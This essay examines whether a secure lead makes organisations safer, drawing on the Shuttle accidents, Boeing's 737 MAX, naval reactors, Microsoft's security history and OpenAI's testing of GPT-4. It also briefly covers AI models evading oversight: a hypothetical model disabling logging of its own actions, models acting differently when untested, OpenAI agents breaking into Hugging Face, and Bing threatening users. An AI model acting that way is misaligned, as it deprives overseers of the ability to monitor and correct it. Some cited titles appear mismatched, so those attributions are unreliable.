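Software security is the closest match in technology, and it suggests that a lead could have opposite effects on different kinds of safety work. Customers notice when a model deletes their files or leaks their data, and they can move to a rival. A lab with a secure lead would have less reason to hurry those repairs. Customers cannot see whether thieves could steal the model's weights, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects no signs of testing. Rivals put little pressure on a lab to work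 on such problems, and a lab could lose customers by spending time on them. A lab that no longer feared its rivals could do more of this work.

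## Does success dull attention to danger? The accident record

Accident rates can show whether rich or protected companies are safer, but not how people inside a company stop noticing a danger. Investigations of single disasters give better evidence on that. Two of the most thorough followed the losses of the Space Shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts on board. Both times NASA, the US space agency, had known for years about the fault that destroyed the Shuttle but had kept flying because earlier flights with that fault had returned safely.

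### How a fault became normal

The Shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. On the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them. Engineers studied the damage, decided that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and recommended flying again.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, treats this as the critical decision. From then on, engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, instead of with the original design. The damage was intermittent, so a few clean flights after each repair seemed to show that the repair had worked. In January 1985, after three freezing nights on the launch pad, gas got past the first ring and reached the second. Engineers suspected the cold, but they did not expect such weather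 again and nobody hurried to test its effect. By the middle of that year, the rings were eroding on every flight. The team found this reassuring because the damage matched its predictions.

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was colder than for any previous shuttle flight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA managers expected them to prove that launching was unsafe, although engineers normally had to prove that it was safe. The engineers couldn't, because nobody had run the tests. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

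Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, and concludes that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. NASA's managers had followed every launch rule, and the engineers who objected to the launch had repeatedly recommended flying with the same joints on earlier flights. A company therefore can't prevent the problem just by hiring honest people.

NASA came to accept Columbia's fault as normal even sooner. Foam insulation often broke off the fuel tank and damaged the tiles that protected the Shuttle from heat. The design did not allow for this either, but NASA had budgeted for tile repairs before the first launch, so foam damage looked like a maintenance cost from the start. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters on the Shuttle Atlantis. NASA gave the incident a lower priority than earlier foam losses and put off the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's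 flight.

In January 2003, foam struck Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers had already decided that foam did not threaten safety and refused the request. A computer model predicted that the foam would break through the heat protection, according to a history published by NASA (2006). The engineers dismissed the prediction as too cautious, since the piece was 640 times larger than any the model could reliably handle. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth.

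An AI lab could go through the same steps. Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes switches off logging of its own actions. The staff decide this is tolerable because a separate monitoring system would catch anything serious, and they release the model. The next model does it more often, but nobody is surprised any more. Eventually an engineer relaxes the monitoring system because it has never caught anything and slows everyone down.

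### What a clean record proves

Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue in *Challenger* that repeated success changes what decision-makers believe about the odds of success. Engineers and managers, whose goals differ somewhat, keep adjusting a system as they learn from experience. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning and think it lowers the chance of success until something serious fails.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100.

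The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger could not justify the managers' confidence. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 50 risk of disaster, the Shuttle would have had a 62% chance of completing all 24 safely. Similarly, ten uneventful releases would not prove that a lab's models are safe.

A clean record is even more misleading if people respond to it by cutting precautions. Suppose a lab's first release carries a 1% risk of disaster. After each safe release, the lab trims its checks a little, making the next release 1.25 times as risky.

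| Release | Risk of disaster at this release | Chance of a clean record so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 99% |
| 5th | 2.4% | 92% |
| 10th | 7.5% | 71% |
| 15th | 23% | 31% |

After ten releases, the lab would probably still have a perfect record and its managers would feel vindicated, but the tenth release would have been more than seven times as risky as the first.

### Success or scarcity

NASA was the only American organisation that flew people into space, but it had too little slack to count as a secure leader in the sense that matters here. Its record is therefore poor evidence of what happens to one.

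NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) recounts that within months of the first Moon landing in 1969, the White House cut NASA's request for the next budget from $4.5 billion to $3.3 billion. NASA won approval for the Shuttle partly by promising that it would fly often and cover much of its own cost. Until the Challenger accident, NASA also sold satellite launches in competition with Europe's Ariane rocket. After the Cold War, NASA lost the Soviet rival that had justified its spending. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Shuttle's budget then fell by about 40% in purchasing power over a decade, while its workforce shrank from about 30,000 to 17,500.

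Vaughan puts much of the blame on this scarcity. In her chapter of the NASA history, she argues that White House and congressional decisions left NASA with more work than it could afford, and that managers came to care most about schedules and efficiency. She rejects the idea that complacent or careless individuals caused the accidents. On her account, a richer NASA might have tested the O-rings in the cold and fixed the foam.

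Yet pressure alone doesn't explain which faults NASA ignored. When engineers found damaged wiring or cracks in the fuel system, NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, even though this put it behind schedule. It kept flying with eroded O-rings and falling foam because earlier flights had survived them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described NASA's safety culture as "reactive, complacent, and dominated by unjustified optimism".

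The evidence therefore supports both causes. Success led people to think certain faults were harmless, and because time and money were scarce, those faults got neither. Success also made the scarcity worse, since each safe flight made it easier to argue that the Shuttle needed fewer safety staff. A lab with a long clean record could face the same argument from its finance department, even if it had plenty of money.

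Neither accident shows how success would have affected an agency with time and money to spare. A lab that pulled ahead would also be less likely than NASA to lose its funding, because it could earn money from customers even without a rival to beat.

### Learning from failure, and forgetting

In 2010, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai published a larger study of success and failure in more than 4,600 rocket launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Of these launches, 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later.

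Madsen and Desai also estimated that after one year, an organisation retained 89% of what it had learned from a failure but only 34% of what it had learned from a success. At those rates, after three years it would retain 70% of the lesson from the failure and 4% of the lesson from the success.

NASA did little to investigate the piece of foam that hit a booster in October 2002, because the flight was a success. The loss of Columbia a few months later led to 29 recommendations. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports that Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, though they said it might occur elsewhere.

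This is weaker evidence of complacency than it first appears, because Madsen and Desai inferred knowledge from later launch results and did not observe what engineers knew or how carefully they worked. An organization can also learn little from success without becoming careless because of it. Other research on learning from failure is mixed. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* contrasts studies of company records, which mostly find that companies learn from failure, with fieldwork that makes this finding seem surprising. *Driven to Distraction* (2022) argues that when people blame a failure on human error, the error draws their attention away from other causes.

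Organisations can forget even the lessons of a serious failure. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler used the two Shuttle accidents to develop a theory of why organisations relapse, then tested it on drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as one that led them to withdraw an unsafe drug or add a prominent new warning to a drug's label.

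After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. The extra caution then faded. Haunschild and her colleagues attribute this to staff turnover, new executives, reorganisations, impatient investors and complacency after a long period without serious errors. Polidoro says that no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and on its other goals.

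Patents and trials measure what companies worked on, so the study can't show how many patients the extra caution protected. It also doesn't separate complacency from other causes of forgetting, most of which could affect a struggling company as easily as a leader. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a lab's behaviour just after an accident will last. OpenAI paused some of its frontier work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but its behaviour after a year without such an incident would be better evidence of whether its caution lasts.

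### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a company can ignore danger because it feels threatened. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken much longer to develop than an update of the 737. In July 2011, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing committed to updating the 737 the following month.

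The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for their 737 pilots, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died.

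The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to compromise safety in order to cut costs and protect the schedule. This fits the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which taking precautions is more likely to lose a competitor the race when the gap is narrow. Boeing was short of time rather than money, since it spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and early 2019.

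Success also played some part. The older 737 had flown for decades, and Boeing relied on that history when it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault. But Boeing was hurrying because of competition from Airbus. If it had been two years ahead, it would have had much less reason to update an old design instead of starting again, though it might still have been careless in other ways.

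### Organisations that stay wary

Some organisations have long safe records and do not seem to grow careless. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying several of these "high-reliability organisations", as they called them, including US air traffic control and the navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Most had little or no commercial competition, which suggests that a secure position does not always lead to complacency.

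The US Navy's reactor programme has perhaps the most impressive safety record. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted more than 5,500 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. Luck is unlikely to explain this. If each reactor had carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident each year, the chance of having none would have been about 0.4%.

The navy gives authority over technical requirements to people who are not responsible for cost or schedule. A manager who wants to relax a requirement has to persuade them, so a programme can't easily redefine a fault as normal on its own. Senior officials ask for dissenting opinions, and if they hear none, they must look for weaknesses themselves. The programme's director serves for at least eight years, which slows the loss of knowledge through turnover. By 2003, the programme had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger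 accident, whereas NASA was not using its own accidents to train new engineers.

The navy adopted similar rules for the rest of the submarine after the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Its SUBSAFE programme uses a separate organisation to check that each submarine meets the requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure. The programme has used that protection to stay strict, which gives some support to the view that a secure lead can help a company maintain safety.

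Outside inspection helps because an inspector who did not accept the first fault has less reason to accept the second. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, stresses the role of such outside "watchers" in his chapter of the NASA history. He also finds that reliable organisations reward people who discover and report errors, without looking for someone to blame. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of to the FAA. They can usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Such reports let an organisation learn from mistakes when accidents are rare.

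Employees also need to be able to stop work in practice. On the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board found otherwise. Engineers who wanted a photograph of the shuttle during Columbia's flight struggled to get even that.

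### Why critics doubt the exceptions

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that good management can't make every technology safe. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways nobody predicted. If the parts also affect each other quickly, operators have no time to work out what is happening. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complicated.

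A safeguard can also fail for the same reason as the thing it protects. Challenger's O-rings came in pairs, but the cold stiffened both. A lab that uses one AI model to monitor another may have the same problem if training has given both models the same flaws.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He studied the control of US nuclear weapons during the Cold War, where high-reliability theory seemed likely to do well. The armed forces had generous budgets, strict discipline and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident. Sagan still found a long series of near misses.

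During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

Sagan found that people in such organisations often hid near misses to avoid blame, or treated them as proof that the safeguards worked. Supporters of high-reliability theory can answer that no American nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, though Sagan thinks luck had a lot to do with that. The armed forces had plenty of money and good intentions, so his study seriously challenges the view that these are enough to keep an organisation safe.

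Researchers picked high-reliability organisations because of their good records, so some of these organisations may have been lucky. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near an airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA, which runs US air traffic control, already had records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport since late 2021. Air traffic control had an excellent safety record and a system for reporting mistakes, but the FAA had not acted on the data.

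The navy's record is harder to dismiss, but its reactors are a mature technology that changes slowly, so its engineers usually know what normal operation looks like and can write strict requirements for it. A frontier lab releases a new kind of model every few months, before anyone fully understands the last one. In that respect it is closer to NASA, which flew an experimental vehicle as though it were an ordinary one. A lab that copied the navy's methods would still have to apply them to models whose normal behaviour nobody yet knows.

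## Microsoft's security as a dominant software vendor, 1995 to 2026

Microsoft is a good test of how a technology company handles safety when rivals cannot easily replace it. Unlike NASA, which was short of money, it has been rich and commercially secure for about thirty years, and unlike the navy, it has customers to win. Its mistakes can hurt hospitals, governments and more than a billion users. In those thirty years Microsoft neglected security, reformed, slipped back, and began a second reform that is still under way.

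Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who heard the US government's monopoly case against Microsoft, found in 1999 that Windows had held over 90% of its market in every year of the previous decade. Software companies wrote programs for Windows because most people had it, and people bought it because those programs ran on it. A rival could not break into the market just by being safer. Like an AI lab whose model is months ahead, Microsoft could slow down without losing its place, although its products had no such lead in quality.

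### The browser war and the worms

In 1995 Microsoft was behind on the web, where most people browsed with Netscape Navigator. That May, Bill Gates, then chief executive, told his managers to give the internet the highest importance. Microsoft released six major versions of Internet Explorer in six years and gave it away with Windows. By 2002 well over 90% of web users had it. Microsoft released version 7 more than five years after version 6.

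In August 2004, Microsoft strengthened Internet Explorer's security as part of a free update to Windows XP. Firefox, a free rival, had its first full release that November, and Gates announced Internet Explorer 7 in February 2005. Attacks were enough to make Microsoft repair the old browser, but it seems to have needed a competitor before it built a new one.

Microsoft added some of its browser's riskiest features while it was racing Netscape. From 1996, for example, a web page could offer Explorer users small programs called ActiveX controls, which had wide access to the PC once they ran. The quiet life of a dominant firm therefore doesn't explain why the browser was so insecure in the first place. The timing fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a close race makes teams cut corners. Winning the race then removed much of the pressure to fix the resulting flaws. In Swoyer's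 *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (2002), Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC complains that Microsoft had patched one product after another for years instead of rethinking the design, even though its customers were protesting loudly.

In July 2001 a worm, or self-copying program, called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. It exploited a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's software for running websites. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier, but the server edition of Windows 2000 installed IIS automatically, and many owners did not know they had it. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September, spreading through IIS, email and Internet Explorer. Within days the consultancy Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to IIS immediately.

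Microsoft had reason to take that advice seriously, because it did not dominate the web server market. Apache, a free alternative, already ran more websites than IIS.

### Ten weeks without new features

On 15 January 2002 Gates, by then chairman and chief software architect, told every employee that security now came before new features. The Register published the memo and complained that Microsoft had taken years to stop its Outlook email program from launching dangerous attachments. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the memo as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it had a better chance of succeeding than the others because it came from the top.

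Microsoft's history, *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, traces the memo to Code Red, Nimda and an earlier email worm. Fisher (2002), in *Gates*, connected the memo with the approaching launch of .NET, a set of tools for building internet services, which businesses would be reluctant to adopt from a company with a poor reputation for security. Persuasion inside the company seems to have helped too. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard recalls explaining security flaws to Gates for two hours in December 2001 and giving him a book on the subject, which Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read.

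The New York Times reported that 7,000 programmers would stop development for February. But in *Gates Memo*, an early 2003 update to customers, Gates wrote that 8,500 Windows engineers had stopped their normal work for ten weeks. They learned to write safer code and searched the existing code for holes. They also practised threat modelling, which means listing the ways an attacker might abuse a feature before anyone does. According to Gates, threat modelling turned up half of the bugs they found.

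Press reports put the cost of the halt at about $100 million, roughly a quarter of 1% of the more than $38 billion Microsoft held in cash and short-term investments that summer. The delay mattered more, since the next version of Windows for servers did not go on sale until April 2003. A company in a desperate race would have found it much harder to spare those ten weeks. This is the clearest case in Microsoft's history of a dominant company using its spare money and time for safety.

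In 2004 Microsoft turned the emergency measures into permanent rules, which it called the Security Development Lifecycle. Teams had to train their engineers, model threats during design and use automated tools to check for common errors. A central security team reviewed each product before release. Like the navy's reactor programme, this gave some authority to people who were not responsible for the product's schedule.

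Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped design the process, reported that Microsoft had issued 62 bulletins about serious flaws in Windows 2000 and 24 about Windows Server 2003 over a similar period after its release. Microsoft later counted 119 flaws in Windows XP in its first year and 66 in its successor, Windows Vista, in its first year. These are Microsoft's own figures, and the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look. But Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reports that ten years after the memo, specialists inside and outside the company thought Windows had become much harder to break into.

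But the improvement was slow. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that also existed in Windows Server 2003, which engineers had just spent ten weeks checking. Microsoft responded by moving staff from the next version of Windows to a free 2004 update to Windows XP, which turned on a firewall by default.

### Whether dominance is itself a danger

A month after Blaster, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's market share was itself dangerous. When nearly all computers run the same system, an attacker who finds one flaw can attack nearly all of them. They compared this to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

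They also blamed Microsoft's business strategy. Tying its products closely together made it harder for customers to leave, but it also made the software more complex, and complex software has more flaws. They wanted governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than half the computers in any critical industry. *The Cost of Principle* (2003) highlights their fear that Microsoft would use security as a reason to lock customers in further.

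The report was easy to criticize because its sponsor was a trade association that Datamation described as an adversary of Microsoft. Daniel Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @stake over the report. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, the company said he had not obtained its approval. Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, attacked the argument itself in an essay, *The Monoculture Hype*.

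An example shows why the two sides could disagree. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that lets attackers cripple all the computers running it. If everyone uses one system, there is a 10% chance of losing every computer. If half use one system and half use another, the chance of losing every computer falls to 1%, but there is an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is the same. Variety is worth having if losing every computer would be much more than twice as bad as losing half, and if running two systems does not cost too much. It would help less if attackers could easily find a flaw in both.

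Three years later, in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, Geer said that the risks were unchanged, but that Microsoft's plans for its software gave him a sense of "total vindication". His argument doesn't depend on complacency, because a dominant company could be more careful than any of its rivals and still cause more damage when it failed, given how many more people relied on it. If most businesses came to use one lab's model, they would share its flaws in the same way.

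### Old keys and federal contracts

In September 2014, seven months after Satya Nadella became chief executive, Microsoft broke up its Trustworthy Computing group during a large round of layoffs. It cut some of the jobs and moved other staff to its cloud and legal divisions. Microsoft kept the Security Development Lifecycle, and putting security experts closer to the engineers had some advantages, but no single group now had the same standing to argue for security across the company. Microsoft had a new chief executive, a reorganisation and a long time since its last crisis, all of which Haunschild and her colleagues listed among the reasons drug companies forget.

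Microsoft was competing hard in these years. It had largely lost the phone market and was trying to catch Amazon in cloud computing, where customers rent computing power and software over the internet.

In June 2024 the news organisation ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer. Harris said that in 2016 he discovered a weakness in a program that many organisations used to give staff a single login for several services. An intruder who had taken over the right server could forge logins and enter the organisation's cloud accounts undetected. Harris wanted to tell customers to switch off a convenient login feature until Microsoft had a proper fix. He said colleagues objected that a public warning could endanger a huge federal cloud contract and help a competitor.

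Microsoft did not make the change Harris wanted. Russian hackers later used the weakness in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020 and reached several US government agencies. Microsoft's security staff had argued that an attacker would already need to be deep inside a customer's network to use it, and the company told ProPublica that protecting customers was always its highest priority. Much of this account rests on Harris's memory, although former colleagues supported parts of it. If he is right, Microsoft didn't fix the weakness because it was competing hard for new business.

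### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The best account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry members that the US government set up to investigate major cyberattacks.

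The hackers had stolen a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft used to sign digital passes. Anyone with the key could forge a pass that the email service would accept. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. At the time, staff replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand. After one replacement contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether. It had no system to warn anyone about old keys.

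The stolen key should have opened only consumer accounts, but it also opened the accounts of companies and government departments because Microsoft had published its consumer and business keys in one combined list without properly updating the software that distinguished between them. The service also did not check whether Microsoft had issued a pass.

Microsoft fixed a problem that its customers could see by making a hidden one worse. A frontier lab could do the same by loosening a security control that keeps interrupting its service.

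State Department staff discovered the intrusion, using a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the theft but could not tell the board how or when it had happened. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation. It soon realised this was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

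The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It blamed decisions that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management", and thought Microsoft had moved away from the principles in Gates's memo.

A lack of money cannot have been the obstacle. Microsoft made a profit of $72 billion in the financial year ending in June 2023. In August 2021, after a White House meeting, it had promised to spend $20 billion on security over five years. Some of that was for security products to sell, and a large budget did not guarantee that anyone would replace an old key.

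The board also compared Microsoft with its competitors. After hackers broke into Google in 2009, the company rebuilt its login systems. It began recording each pass it issued, where possible, and replacing keys automatically. Amazon gave each customer separate keys limited to specific actions. The board relied partly on what these companies said about themselves, and they had an interest in looking better than Microsoft. Still, the board found that every protection it recommended was already in use at one or more large providers.

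This comparison makes it harder to blame market leadership. American Banker's *Wyden demands FTC probe Microsoft for cyber 'negligence'* gives Amazon 31% of the cloud market, Microsoft 25% and Google 11%. Amazon, the leader, had better protection against this kind of attack than Microsoft, which was trying to catch up. But Microsoft could sell its cloud services to organisations that already depended on Windows and Office, and those customers could not easily leave after a breach. It was under pressure to grow and had much less reason to fear being punished for poor security.

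### A second reform

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. Before the end of the month, Russian hackers began another intrusion, in which they read senior executives' email and later accessed some of the company's source code. In May 2024, a month after the board's report, Nadella told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had in 2002.

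This time Microsoft tied executives' pay to security. Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress in June 2024 that cybersecurity would decide a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus. Nadella's cash bonus for that year was also cut by about half, to $5.2 million, at his own request. But his total pay rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly in shares, so the penalty was small compared with what he gained from the company's growth.

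In its April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, Microsoft put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work, compared with roughly 1,600 for the 2002 halt. Microsoft had grown a great deal by then. The 2002 halt took about 17% of its workforce for ten weeks, while the later effort took the equivalent of about 15% for 11 months.

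The figures are hard to compare, because Microsoft decides what counts as security work, and some of it would have happened anyway. Microsoft also kept building new products. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* makes this objection, rejecting Microsoft's claim to the largest security effort in history while granting that the effort seems sincere. The board had asked Microsoft's leaders to consider giving new features a lower priority until security was substantially better, but the company was adding AI to nearly everything it sold.

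Progress has been uneven. In April 2025, CIO Dive reported that Microsoft was close to finishing five of its 28 objectives and had made significant progress on 11 more. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. The number with at least significant progress rose from 16 to 18 in 15 months. If the list still has 28 objectives, ten had not yet made significant progress, though Microsoft may have made some of the targets harder.

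*Securing our future* (2026) reports some impressive results. Logins that resist phishing (the theft of passwords through fake messages) now protect 99.97% of the combinations of users and devices at Microsoft. The company has also removed 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. Microsoft chose which figures to publish, and they measure precautions rather than how many attacks those precautions stopped.

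### Failures since 2024

In May 2025 a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin showed how to break into SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. Microsoft released an incomplete fix in July. Attackers got around it within days and broke into hundreds of organisations before Microsoft issued an emergency repair. According to press reports, the victims included the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons. The flaw affected only the copies of SharePoint that customers run on their own machines, an older business than the cloud version. If Microsoft gives most of its attention to products that are still growing, customers who depend on older ones may get less protection.

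The same month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department computer systems. The American "digital escorts" who supervised them often had less technical skill than the engineers. Microsoft stopped the practice after the report.

In September 2025 the Democratic senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, to investigate Microsoft. Wyden (2025) accused the company of "gross cybersecurity negligence" that had exposed hospitals to ransomware, in which criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment. He objected in particular that Windows still accepted an encryption method from the 1980s. The Star's *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'* (2025) quotes him saying that customers had "no choice" because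 of Microsoft's "near-monopoly over enterprise IT". He also likened Microsoft to an arsonist who sells firefighting services to his victims. Microsoft replied that it was phasing out the old encryption method, and that removing it at once would break many customers' systems.

By early 2023 Microsoft was selling more than $20 billion of security products a year. That business gives it a reason to employ good security researchers, but also to charge for protection that customers might expect to be standard, as it did with the log used to detect the 2023 intrusion.

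In February 2026 Nadella replaced Charlie Bell, the head of security, with Hayete Gallot, who had been running customer relations at Google Cloud. Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, reads this as a sign that Microsoft now cares more about selling security products than about making its own products secure. But Nadella (2026), in *Updates in two of our core priorities*, says that Bell wanted to return to engineering and that the two of them had planned the change for some time. CRN's *Microsoft Hires Ex-Google Cloud President Hayete Gallot As New Security Chief* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson on the "next phase of growth" in security. That phrase fits Uren's interpretation, though one appointment is weak evidence that Microsoft is again neglecting security.

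Microsoft introduced a flaw in its identity service, Entra, on 23 July 2026, less than two weeks after publishing its latest progress report. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data*, reports that Microsoft found the flaw on 9 November and fixed it ten days later. By then attackers had collected administrators' email addresses and details about customers' accounts. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*, warns that this information could help them with phishing. The breach was much less serious than the 2023 theft, since the attackers could not read anyone's mailbox, but it happened in the kind of system that the reforms were supposed to fix first.

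The number of flaws Microsoft has fixed this year is much less alarming than it looks. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the 1,093 fixes in November with an average of about 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft credits AI with finding many of the November flaws. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counts 5,552 flaws for the year to the end of November, 4.7 times as many as in 2025, but attackers had exploited 21 of them, compared with 23 the year before. A careful company would also report more flaws if it searched its products with better tools, so the falling counts of the 2000s and the rising counts of 2026 could both be signs of improvement.

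### Who made Microsoft change

| Period | Market position | What Microsoft did about security | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2001 | Dominant on PCs, at first behind in browsers | Patched flaws one at a time | Netscape, then very little |
| 2002 to 2013 | Dominant on PCs, behind in web servers | Stopped Windows development for ten weeks and set permanent rules | Worms, and customers who could leave |
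| 2014 to 2023 | Dominant in office software, behind Amazon in the cloud | Broke up its central security group and put off important repairs | Competition for cloud customers and federal contracts |
| Late 2023 to 2026 | Much the same | Put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers on security and changed bonuses | Foreign hackers, then the US government |

Attacks preceded both reforms but were not enough on their own. Email worms had embarrassed Microsoft before 2001, and the SolarWinds attack did not stop it from leaving an old key in use. Microsoft changed most when others could also penalize it for a failure. In 2002 this was mainly customers, who could choose other web servers. In 2024 it was mainly the US government, which was a huge customer and could embarrass the company publicly.

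Microsoft's dominance gave it the money to improve security. It could stop work on its most important product for ten weeks, and later assign the equivalent of tens of thousands of engineers to security, without risking its survival. But for most of the period, dominance gave Microsoft no reason to do this work, and it probably weakened one, because customers who cannot leave are a smaller threat. Microsoft's revenue grew by about 15% in the financial year after the board's report. At the end of 2025, outside shareholders' stock was worth $3.6 trillion, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026).

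Gates's role in the first reform is the main reason not to attribute everything to outside pressure. No regulator made him stop Windows development, and a smaller gesture might have satisfied customers. Microsoft's secure market position then helped it keep up the effort for about a decade. This gives some support to the view that a well-meaning leading company will use its slack for safety, though the effort faded after Microsoft changed chief executives.

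The relapse came while Microsoft was secure in its old markets and racing in a new one. A frontier lab could end up in the same position. It might have the best model by a wide margin but be behind in consumer apps or in designing its own chips, and managers might put its spare money and best engineers into catching up.

An AI lab's customers can leave more easily than Microsoft's could, but they have little reason to leave over a danger to other people. Microsoft's second security reform is the closer parallel for that kind of danger, and it began only after hackers had read the email of senior US officials.

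## OpenAI after ChatGPT: safety resources during and after its lead

Microsoft has dominated its main market for decades, but OpenAI's longest lead, with GPT-4, lasted only about a year. Since early 2024 OpenAI has mostly been in a close race. If a lead lets a company devote more resources to safety, we would expect OpenAI to have put more into testing and safety research while GPT-4 was ahead, and less as its rivals caught up.

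### Six months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it on 14 March 2023. More than 50 outside experts searched for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

OpenAI also worried that the release would make its rivals hurry. It asked forecasters what would reduce this effect, and they predicted that waiting another six months and launching quietly would help. OpenAI released the model without the six-month wait and published the forecasters' predictions alongside it.

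Even so, OpenAI held back GPT-4 for half a year when nobody else could match it. Safety was only part of the reason, since the work done in those months also made the model more useful. Microsoft also put an early version into its Bing chatbot in February 2023, where it insulted and threatened some users. OpenAI was still mainly a research company when the testing began. ChatGPT came out partway through, in November 2022, and OpenAI has probably not tested a major model under so little commercial pressure since.

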